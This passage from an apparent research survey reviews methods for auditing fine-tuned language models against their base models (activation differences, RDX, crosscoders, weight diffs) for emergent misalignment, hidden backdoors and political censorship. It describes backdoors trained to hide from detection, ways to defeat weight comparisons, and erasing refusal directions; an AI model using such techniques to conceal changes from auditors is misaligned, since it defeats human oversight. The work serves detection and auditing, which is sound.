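Syed (2026), in *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment*, computed a similar average difference in four models with 1 to 3 billion parameters. Syed fine-tuned each model on the insecure code from Betley and colleagues' experiments, ran 115 prompts through both versions, and subtracted the original's average activation from the fine-tuned model's at the last prompt token in the last layer. Projecting activations onto the resulting direction separated the two versions with 99.6 percent accuracy in every model family.

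This accuracy is weak evidence about misalignment, because the direction is by definition the one along which the averages differ. Any training that shifts all activations in the same way would give a similar result. As a control, Syed trained one model on secure code and found 50 percent accuracy and zero effect size. But a zero effect would mean that this training barely changed the average activation, whereas Drake and Eberstadt found a large change common to secure and insecure code, so the control would be worth repeating.

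The steering results are more useful. Syed counted replies that contained code, code-like text or references to insecure programming. This measures unwanted code rather than malice. The table shows the number of such replies out of 115, using the most effective steering strength:

| Model | Original | Original plus direction | Fine-tuned | Fine-tuned minus direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 4 | 14 | 70 | 32 |
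| Llama-3.2-1B | 4 | 4 | 83 | 32 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 4 | 4 | 49 | 28 |
| Ministral-3-3B | 4 | 4 | 55 | 17 |

Subtracting the direction reduced the count by 21 to 51 replies, or 18 to 44 percentage points. Random directions of the same length had much smaller effects in three of the families, but in Gemma the comparison depended on which random direction Syed drew. Adding the direction to the original models had little effect in Qwen and none in the others, so a direction may not be enough to cause a behavior even if subtracting it suppresses that behavior.

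Syed appears to have steered only at the last token of the prompt. A change made there after the last layer can influence the reply only through its first token, so the direction may mainly control whether a reply opens with code. Similarly, the last-layer vector that Sinii and colleagues trained worked mainly through the word "To".

Syed also fitted linear maps between the models' activations and used them to transfer directions from one family to another. Six of the 12 transfers reduced the number of replies with unwanted code by 13 to 46, and the other six changed it by at most one. Directions from Llama worked in no other family, and no direction from another family worked in Gemma. Even in the six apparent successes, at least one control direction produced half the reduction or more. Anyone checking a derivative model should therefore compute the direction from that model and its own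 base. This takes one pass per prompt through each model, but the change has to appear on the prompts used.

### Inputs that only one model groups together

A change can also rearrange the representations of inputs without moving their average. *Representational Difference Explanations* (Kondapaneni, Mac Aodha and Perona, 2025) introduces RDX, a method for finding sets of inputs that one model places close together and the other does not.

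For each input, RDX ranks all the others by distance, separately in model A and model B. If input j is the a-th nearest to input i in A and the b-th nearest in B, the score for the pair is

g = tanh(γ(a − b) / min(a, b))

where γ controls how quickly the score levels off. A negative score means the two inputs are closer in A. Dividing by the smaller rank makes changes among near neighbors count for more. If j moves from first place in A to 101st in B, the fraction is −100, but if it moves from 500th to 600th, it is only −0.2. RDX then groups inputs whose pairwise scores are strongly negative, and a person examines each group to see what its members have in common.

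In one test, Kondapaneni and colleagues compared two training stages of a small network that recognizes the handwritten digits 3, 5 and 8. Its accuracy was 94 percent at the earlier stage and 98 percent at the later one. A standard method that breaks activations into concepts gave practically the same explanations for both stages, because it displayed the clearest examples of each concept and the stages differed on unclear ones. RDX found the images that the network grouped together only at the earlier stage.

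RDX needs no training and no prior idea of what changed, though the sample has to include the inputs that the models represent differently. It computes the distance between every pair of inputs, which is about 50 million distances per model for 10,000 inputs. Applied to a base model and its derivative, it could in principle return the harmful requests that only the base model groups together. But the researchers tested it on image models, and it can miss some of the same changes as CKA. A constant shift or a reflection changes no distances, so RDX would miss both at the layer where they occur. A small component also has little effect on distances. In the 42-component layer, a component of variance 1 accounts for 1 percent of the average squared distance between inputs, so erasing it would mostly reorder neighbors that were almost equally far away.

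### Feature dictionaries trained on both models

Wang and colleagues compared GPT-4o's features before and after fine-tuning with a sparse autoencoder trained on the original model, which may lack features for anything the fine-tuning introduced. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, proposed training a single dictionary on both models. In the version used for model diffing, each feature has one strength per input, f, but two directions, b for the base and c for the derivative:

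base activation ≈ f₁b₁ + f₂b₂ + … + b₀

derivative activation ≈ f₁c₁ + f₂c₂ + … + c₀

Only a few strengths can be above zero for any input, and the vectors b₀ and c₀ are constants. After training, researchers compare the lengths of each feature's two directions, b and c. If ‖c‖ / (‖b‖ + ‖c‖) is near 0.5, both models use the feature. If it is near 1, the feature seems to belong only to the derivative model.

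The crosscoder's constants, b₀ and c₀, can absorb a shift that is the same for every input, so the crosscoder may have no feature for the change that the activation difference lens detects. Comparing b₀ with c₀ can reveal that shift.

Many features that seem new in a chat model already exist in its base model. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) examined the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. The original method for training crosscoders penalizes the length of every direction, so it can shrink a feature's base direction to zero even though the base model uses the feature weakly. It can also represent one shared concept with different features in the two models. Most of the 3,176 features that looked exclusive to the chat model were such artifacts. Keeping only the strongest features in each batch of inputs, without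 penalizing length, largely solved the problem. The remaining chat-specific features included several that represent different reasons to refuse.

Fine-tuning can also rotate a feature's direction, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) warns that dictionary methods can't yet distinguish a rotated feature from a new one.

Crosscoders also tend to miss small changes, for much the same reason as CKA. They are trained to reconstruct activations accurately, and a rare, low-variance change contributes little to the reconstruction error. *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) therefore adds a penalty for failing to reconstruct the difference between the two models' activations. It also reserves most of the dictionary for features that the models don't share, and uses only these features to reconstruct the difference.

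They tried this on 10 fine-tuned models, including several with emergent misalignment, and in all 10 found at least one feature that affected the trained behavior when they steered with it. Older crosscoders succeeded on at most six. In the misaligned models, one feature controlled harmful advice and another controlled refusal. To check for false alarms, they also trained a dictionary on two identical copies of a model. The length ratios stayed between 0.492 and 0.506, so the method produced no false differences.

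This method requires training on about 200 million tokens, roughly 4,000 times as many as the activation difference lens runs through each model. Kassem and colleagues found that the two methods revealed about the same amount, except on the model trained to love cats, where the lens did better.

Crosscoders can also compare unrelated models, whose activations can't simply be subtracted. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, trained a crosscoder on 100 million pairs of activations from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, with some features dedicated to each model. One of Qwen's features controlled alignment with the Chinese Communist Party's positions. Strengthening it produced propaganda about Tiananmen Square, and weakening it replaced the model's usual refusal with a more truthful answer. A feature in Llama made the model assert American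 superiority.

Nobody had to specify these differences in advance, but finding them took a lot of sorting because most of the supposedly exclusive features did not correspond to a meaningful difference in behavior. The feature for party positions appeared in every training run, and the one for American superiority appeared in four of five. Jiralerspong and Bricken also report that their method can work poorly when comparing a base model with its derivative, which is the comparison that matters most here.

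### Changes that appear only on a trigger

A backdoor is a hidden behavior that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as a rare string or a certain topic. If a researcher already knows the trigger, finding what changed in the model is fairly easy. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026), for instance, runs triggered prompts through a clean and an altered model and ranks features by how much they changed. It is harder to find the change in a derivative model when the trigger is unknown.

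In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) studied this case with five backdoors in a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model. One model mentioned whales in 94 percent of its replies to triggered prompts and in none of its other replies. The backdoor still made whale words slightly more probable in ordinary text. The researchers then trained a second version with a penalty on the probability of those words whenever the trigger was absent.

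They also compared the models' weights. For every matrix that writes to the residual stream, they subtracted the base's version from the derivative's, found the directions in which the difference writes most strongly, and translated these into words. In the most successful variant, they first multiplied each direction by a matrix that estimates how later layers would transform it. The table gives the best rank of any whale word among 72,558 candidates:

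| What the method compares | Ordinary backdoor | Backdoor trained to hide |
|---|---|---|
| Average activations, logit lens | 131 | 13,983 |
| Output probabilities | 1 | 8,582 |
| Weights, logit lens | 28 | 17 |
| Weights, adjusted for later layers | 1 | 1 |

A small addition to the training hid the backdoor from the first two methods. It didn't affect the weight comparison because that method runs no text through the derivative model. The adjusted version placed a relevant word in its top ten in 11 of the researchers' 12 main tests.

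Comparing weights is even more direct for the low-rank edits described earlier. If someone has erased a refusal direction from the weights, subtracting the base model's weights reveals that same direction in every edited matrix. If someone has merged a rank-one adapter into the model, the same subtraction recovers the adapter's contribution, apart from rounding errors.

Someone who wants to hide a change can defeat the weight comparison too. Reordering an MLP's hidden units and their weights doesn't change the model's behavior, but it makes the weight difference large in every direction. Training only the matrices that read from the residual stream also works, because the comparison covers only the matrices that write to it. The activation and output comparisons still detected the backdoor in both cases, so Petrowitsch and colleagues conclude that no single method is enough.

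The researchers also trained control models on the same prompts but with normal answers. The weight comparison ranked refusal words highly in a model whose trigger switched off refusal. But when both models used low-rank adapters, it ranked those words just as highly in a control that always refused. The high ranking therefore showed that training had affected refusal, not that a trigger could disable it.

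*Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, by Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, reports the same difficulty with a method that retrains a feature dictionary on the new model and its fine-tuning data. Claude flagged 12 percent of the features that changed most as related to a backdoor, but it flagged 17 percent when the researchers repeated the procedure with a model that had never learned the backdoor. The researchers could distinguish the two cases by steering with the features, because only those from the backdoored model produced the hidden behavior. The method also requires the fine-tuning data, which someone auditing another developer's model usually lacks.

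### A protocol for a base model and its derivative

Suppose we want to know whether a derivative model has lost its base model's tendency to refuse. We start with 300 harmful requests and 300 harmless ones, matched for length, format and subject. Changes in general style affect both sets, as the comparison of CKA on harmful and harmless prompts showed. We run the base and the derivative on exactly the same text and, if possible, do the same with a control model fine-tuned from the same base for about as long on harmless data.

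Next we subtract the base model's activations from the derivative's for each prompt and average the differences within each set of prompts, without centering them. We then project these averages onto candidate directions computed from other prompts. For refusal, these are the base model's refusal and harmfulness directions. For character traits, they could be the persona vectors that researchers already use for monitoring. We also project the averages onto a few random directions to estimate how much movement to expect by chance.

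Suppose the projections onto the refusal direction come out as follows:

| Model | Harmful requests | Harmless requests | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 8.0 | 3.0 | 5.0 |
| Control | 7.6 | 2.8 | 4.8 |
| Derivative A | 3.0 | −2.0 | 5.0 |
| Derivative B | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Derivative A has moved by −5 on both sets. The gap between them is the same as in the base, so if nothing else changed, CKA at this layer would be exactly 1. The uncentered difference shows the shift, and the control's small movement suggests that ordinary fine-tuning doesn't explain it. In derivative B, someone has erased the direction, which also removes the gap.

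Neither result establishes that the model refuses less, so the next step is to count refusals on new prompts and check what the other replies contain. To test whether the movement caused any change, we can give the derivative back the base's projection while it answers. If h is the base's activation, h′ the derivative's on the same text, and r̂ the refusal direction, the corrected activation is

h′ + r̂(r̂ᵀh − r̂ᵀh′)

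If refusals return with this correction but not with the same correction along random directions, the movement along r̂ contributed to the loss of refusals. If they don't return, the derivative may be using a different direction, and translating the average difference itself into words is a reasonable way to look for it.

These steps can still miss a behavior if none of the prompts contain its trigger. Subtracting one model's weights from the other's is a useful extra check that takes little compute, because a merged adapter or an erased direction leaves a low-rank difference in the weights regardless of the prompts. But many harmless adapters are also low-rank, so finding such a difference is a reason to run more behavioral tests.

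## What similarity to a base model says about inherited values

Computing a similarity score takes far less work than running these tests, so a government or company that builds on someone else's model may be tempted to rely on the score alone. The reasoning would go roughly like this:

1. The derivative's layers resemble its base model's layers.
2. A model's layers carry its values.
3. So the derivative has its base model's values.

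A model's layers carry its values in a loose sense, because everything the model writes depends on its activations. But a high similarity score would show that a model inherited its base model's values only if every important change in values noticeably lowered the score. A change along a single direction, such as the one Arditi and colleagues found for refusal, can reverse a model's behavior while barely affecting the score.

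The similarity score also depends on how the layers are compared. In *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction*, Potter, Eisape and colleagues (2026) compared 276 pairs drawn from 23 open models, including each model paired with itself. For each pair, they averaged the CKA between every layer of one model and every layer of the other. By this measure even a model compared with itself scores below 1, because its early layers differ from its late ones, and the highest score of any pair was 0.92. When they instead matched each layer with the most similar layer in the other model, every model scored 1 with itself.

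Models from the same family usually had higher scores with one another, but the lowest score, 0.106, was between the 4- and 12-billion-parameter versions of Google's Gemma 3. Scores based on general text agreed relatively poorly with scores based on math word problems.

### Low similarity after language adaptation

Fine-tuning a model for a new language can lower CKA sharply for reasons that have nothing to do with values. Gain, Singh and Ekbal (2026), in *One Model to Translate Them All?*, trained separate copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct to translate between English and four Indian languages, using roughly 5 to 10 million sentence pairs for each. They then computed CKA between each copy and the original model, separately for the source text and the translation. For the copies that translate from English, the results near the output were:

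| Target language | Translation, layer 35 | Translation, layer 36 (last) | English source, layer 36 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 0.88 | 0.27 | 0.60 |
| Bengali | 0.88 | 0.29 | 0.59 |
| Tamil | 0.85 | 0.15 | 0.61 |
| Telugu | 0.85 | 0.15 | 0.60 |

Average CKA was about 0.99 in the first 12 layers. The collapse at the last layer seems to come from learning to write Tamil. The original model could barely translate into Tamil, scoring 0.9 out of 100 on BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation. Training raised the score to 12.6. For copies that translate into English, which the original model already wrote well, CKA on the translations was still 0.69 to 0.82 at the last layer.

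A CKA of 0.15 on Tamil text doesn't by itself show whether a model kept its values. A copy that still refused harmful requests in Tamil and a copy that translated them instead could both have that score. This matters for national models, whose developers may adapt a foreign base to the local language. Someone could present the low score as proof that the model is independent of its base, when it might reflect only that the model learned to write Tamil. Davari and colleagues showed more directly that CKA can be low while a network's outputs stay nearly the same.

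### What carries over from a base model

Similarity to a base model can still be evidence that post-training preserved something specific, such as where the model stores facts. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) studied which parts of a pretrained model survive when developers turn it into an assistant. They had Llama-3.1-8B and its instruction-tuned version judge pairs of true and false statements, such as the claims that Paris is in France and that Seattle is in France. They then copied activations from the true statement's run into the false one's, one layer and token at a time, to see where this moved the answer toward "TRUE". This gave a map of where each model stores facts, and the two models' maps had a correlation of at least 0.98 on all seven datasets.

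They also copied activations between the two models. The base model's activations nearly always worked in the instruction-tuned model, but the reverse often failed. Training had apparently kept the old representations of facts and added new ones.

The direction that separates true statements from false ones also carried over from the base model to the instruction-tuned model. Adding the base model's direction to the instruction-tuned model changed its true-or-false answers about as effectively as adding the instruction-tuned model's own direction.

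Refusal carried over much less well. Du and colleagues took refusal directions from three models and tried each one in the instruction-tuned model. One of the three was Tulu 3, which other developers had fine-tuned from the same base:

| Source of the direction | Harmful requests refused after erasing it | Harmless requests refused after adding it |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 98% | 0% |
| Instruction-tuned model | 1% | 100% |
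| Tulu 3 | 36% | 98% |
| Base model | 95% | 8% |

Refusal directions transfer better from chat models to base models than the reverse. In *Base LLMs refuse too*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) found that base models refused 48 percent of harmful requests, compared with 90 percent for chat models. In two model families, a refusal direction from the chat model could both cause and prevent refusals in the base model. LLaMA 1 7B was an exception. Its pretraining data predated the release of ChatGPT, so it couldn't have learned to refuse from ChatGPT's replies.

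These results are compatible because a base model that seldom refuses may still respond to the chat model's refusal direction, even if a direction computed from its own activations mostly reflects other differences between harmful and harmless prompts. Sharing a refusal direction with another model doesn't determine how often a model refuses. In Du and colleagues' tests, the base Llama refused 21 percent of harmful requests and the instruction-tuned version refused 98 percent.

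Similarity can also predict some behavior. Potter and colleagues had their 276 pairs of models play games, including one in which a model gives a one-word hint and its partner guesses the secret word. The predicted number of correct guesses was 66 percent higher for the most similar pair than for the least similar. More similar pairs also cooperated better in other games, but together they wrote stories and poems that were less original. These associations held after the researchers controlled for model size and differences in ability.

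The association was strongest for similarity in the early layers, and Potter and colleagues suggest that similar models share an understanding of words and their meanings. A derivative could plausibly inherit this understanding from its base, but sharing it is quite different from refusing the same requests or taking the same side in a dispute.

### Representations, dispositions and capacities

"Inherited" can therefore mean three things. A derivative inherits a representation if it still encodes a concept much as its base does. It inherits a disposition if it still behaves as its base does on the relevant prompts. It retains a capacity if it no longer behaves that way by default but a small change would bring the behavior back.

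A high similarity score is mainly evidence that a model inherited the base model's representations. A model can keep those representations but lose a disposition, as when Zhu and colleagues' fine-tuned models still recognized harmful requests but complied with more of them. A model can also have the capacity for a behavior without being disposed to it. In the case of emergent misalignment, the original GPT-4o already represented the persona that fine-tuning brought out.

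The working definition of values covers a model's dispositions, meaning what it refuses, recommends or asserts. Someone who plans to modify the model further also needs to know its capacities, because the next change could switch an old behavior back on.

### Political censorship in Chinese open models

Chinese open-weight models are a good test case because researchers have studied censorship in base models, in derivatives and in a derivative whose maker tried to remove it. The best-known example is R1, a reasoning model that DeepSeek released in early 2025. In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) collected 10,030 English prompts that R1 censors, after discarding any that one of three other models flagged as unsafe. R1 answered 97 percent of these prompts with a stock reply favorable to China and refused the rest outright.

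A derivative can censor topics that its base discusses freely. Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, built a crawler that gathers possible forbidden topics from a model and then checks whether the model refuses requests about them. On a model whose refusal training is public, it found more than four-fifths of the 36 topics. They then ran it on Llama-3.3-70B, from the American company Meta, and on two models descended from it. DeepSeek made one of them by training Llama on R1's outputs. The American search company Perplexity made the other, R1-1776, by retraining DeepSeek's model to remove the censorship:

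| Model | Topics sensitive to the Chinese government |
|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | Answers |
| DeepSeek-R1-70B | Refuses |
| R1-1776-70B, full precision | Answers |
| R1-1776-70B, 8-bit | Refuses 10 groups of topics |

DeepSeek's version could not have inherited its censorship from Llama, which answers these questions. Naseh and colleagues showed that such a change can take little data. They added 30 censored answers about Taiwan to 1,000 reasoning examples and fine-tuned an Alibaba model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on the mixture. The new model censored its answers to 191 of 200 other prompts about Taiwan and also began to censor other topics related to China. Its scores in mathematics and science barely fell.

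Measured censorship in the distilled models (those trained on R1's outputs) varies widely between tests. Naseh and colleagues found censorship in only 0.15 percent of replies from DeepSeek-R1-70B, although the same model refused the sensitive topics in Rager and colleagues' tests. *Steering the CensorShip* (Cyberey and Evans, 2025) found that three smaller distilled models refused 25 to 44 percent of 1,455 sensitive prompts, whereas Naseh and colleagues found rates of at most 0.3 percent for the same three. The choice of prompts probably explains part of the gap. Naseh and colleagues report that an OpenAI model also refused about 83 percent of one public set of China-related prompts, many of which were harmful in their own right. Formatting differences may also have contributed.

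### Directions for censorship

Cyberey and Evans looked for the cause inside one of these distilled models. The model often skipped its usual written reasoning on sensitive prompts, and they found a direction that tracked whether it did so. Sensitive prompts had the largest projections onto this direction, followed by harmful and then harmless ones. Steering along it changed whether the model reasoned and let it discuss subjects it had refused, such as why the Tiananmen Square protests are taboo in China. The model therefore still had this knowledge, even though it was not disposed to share it without steering.

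Frank (2026), in *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, computed a political-sensitivity direction in several models from 24 sensitive prompts and 24 matched controls. Frank reports that removing it eliminated outright refusals, while removing unrelated directions changed refusal rates by at most 8.3 percentage points. But most of these models rarely refused even before the removal. Human raters classified 32 answers from before the removal and 32 from after, and the number of accurate answers rose only from 15 to 17. In Qwen3-8B, removing the direction damaged the model's knowledge, and in some answers it substituted Pearl Harbor for the Tiananmen protests. Removing a direction computed from a wider range of topics lowered that model's refusal rate only from 23.6 to 18.4 percent. The evidence that one direction controls political censorship is therefore weaker than the evidence that one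 direction controls refusal in general.

The evidence that models recognize politically sensitive prompts is clearer. When Frank trained probes on five sensitive topics and tested them on a sixth, average accuracy at the best layer was 94 to 100 percent in eight models. This is better evidence than a probe's accuracy on its own training prompts, because with so few prompts and thousands of dimensions, a probe can fit even randomly shuffled labels perfectly. A companion paper, *How Alignment Routes* (2026), adds that probes can detect sensitivity in each of the models, but the models don't share a common direction for it.

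A model can represent a topic as sensitive without censoring it. Yi-1.5-9B, from the Chinese company 01.AI, refused none of the English political prompts and about 6 percent of the Chinese ones, although probes could detect topic sensitivity in its activations. Frank left this model out of the main results because of data quality problems, so the example is suggestive at best.

A feature shared by a base model and its derivative can also have more than one origin. Jiralerspong and Bricken found a feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party in both Qwen3-8B and a model that DeepSeek derived from it. The derivative may have inherited the feature, but DeepSeek's training could have strengthened or added it, since R1 censors many of the same subjects.

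### A derivative retrained to stop censoring

Perplexity made the full-size R1-1776 by retraining R1 on 40,000 prompts covering about 300 censored topics. Naseh and colleagues independently tested it on 10,030 prompts and found no censorship. They had chosen these prompts because the original R1 censored them, so its 100 percent censorship rate was guaranteed, but the drop to zero is a real result.

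Removing the censorship got the model to answer, but did not guarantee that its answers were accurate. Naseh and colleagues also obtained uncensored answers from the original R1 and used two OpenAI models to judge whether those or R1-1776's answers to the same prompts were more accurate. One judge picked the original's answer 58 percent of the time, and the other picked it 62.5 percent of the time. In one case, R1-1776 wrongly described the dissident Qin Yongmin as a student leader in the 1989 protests.

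Rager and colleagues found a more serious problem in the 70-billion-parameter version. Companies often quantize a model, rounding its weights to lower precision, to make it cheaper to run. R1-1776-70B answered questions about the Tiananmen protests at full precision, but at 8 bits per weight it refused them, as well as questions from the rest of the 10 topic groups. Retraining had evidently suppressed the censorship without removing the capacity for it, and rounding the weights was enough to bring it back.

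No one appears to have published CKA scores comparing R1 with R1-1776, or the full-precision R1-1776 with its 8-bit version. Rounding changes each weight only slightly, so the two versions of R1-1776 would probably score near 1, even though the full-precision one answers and the 8-bit one refuses. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) describes R1's censorship as neither a detachable mask on a neutral model nor an unchangeable part of it, and R1-1776's behavior fits that description well.

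### What a government or company would have to test

Suppose a ministry wants to build a public assistant on R1-1776. A high CKA with R1 would suggest that the model kept R1's general knowledge and probably its ability to recognize politically sensitive subjects, but it would not show whether the model censors them. If the ministry then adapted the model to its own language and CKA fell, the drop would not show that the model had become politically independent of R1.

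The ministry would have to ask the model questions, pairing each sensitive question with a comparable one on another subject. For example, Frank paired prompts about Tiananmen Square with prompts about the 1970 Kent State shootings. In an experiment described in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026), Chinese models refused requests set in China more often than otherwise identical requests in foreign or fictional settings. They also more often refused requests that could mobilize people, even when these were peaceful and supported the government.

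Matched questions help distinguish censorship from general caution. *InfoOps Bench* (2026) compares how often models comply with requests involving ordinary political claims and requests involving 50 factual claims critical of China. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 complied with 70 percent of the ordinary requests and 83 percent of the China-critical ones, so its refusals reflect general caution about politics.

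Counting refusals alone can miss political slant in the answers a model does give. Of 16 Chinese-language prompts, Qwen2.5-7B refused one, Qwen3-8B refused four, and the two Qwen3.5 models refused none. Over the same generations, the answers' average slant toward the party's position rose from 4.33 to 5.00 on a five-point scale. An AI judge gave these scores, and Frank found that such judges agree only moderately with people on fine distinctions, so the increase may not mean much. But all the models scored close to the top of the scale, and the newest ones would have had a perfect result on a test that counted only refusals.

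The tests also have to be in the languages the assistant will use. GLM-Z1, from the Chinese company Zhipu, answered all 32 of Frank's English prompts but refused three of the 16 Chinese ones. In Naseh and colleagues' tests, R1 censored 99.6 percent of the prompts when they were translated into Chinese and 61 percent when they were translated into Farsi.

Small samples can be misleading. When Frank compared models on eight pairs of prompts, the Chinese model Kimi-K2 censored China-related prompts 88 percentage points more often than the matched ones. With 32 pairs, the difference was 9 points.

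The ministry should test for missing facts as well as refusals to answer. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) lists the training text, later fine-tuning and filters around the model as possible sources of DeepSeek's censorship. *Censorship Chokepoints* (2025) warns that training text may already have been censored, so a model could lack information that no one trained it to withhold. Running the weights on the ministry's own computers would at least avoid filters that a provider adds to its service.

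Safety refusals should be tested separately from political censorship. Frank compared the political direction with the direction for refusing harmful requests in five models and found them nearly perpendicular in four. A derivative model could therefore lose its political censorship and keep its safety refusals, or the reverse.

All these tests should use the exact version the public will use, and the ministry should repeat them after any further training or compression. Perplexity had evaluated R1-1776 at full precision, but its public service ran an 8-bit version that censored far more. The company had fixed this by April 8, 2025.
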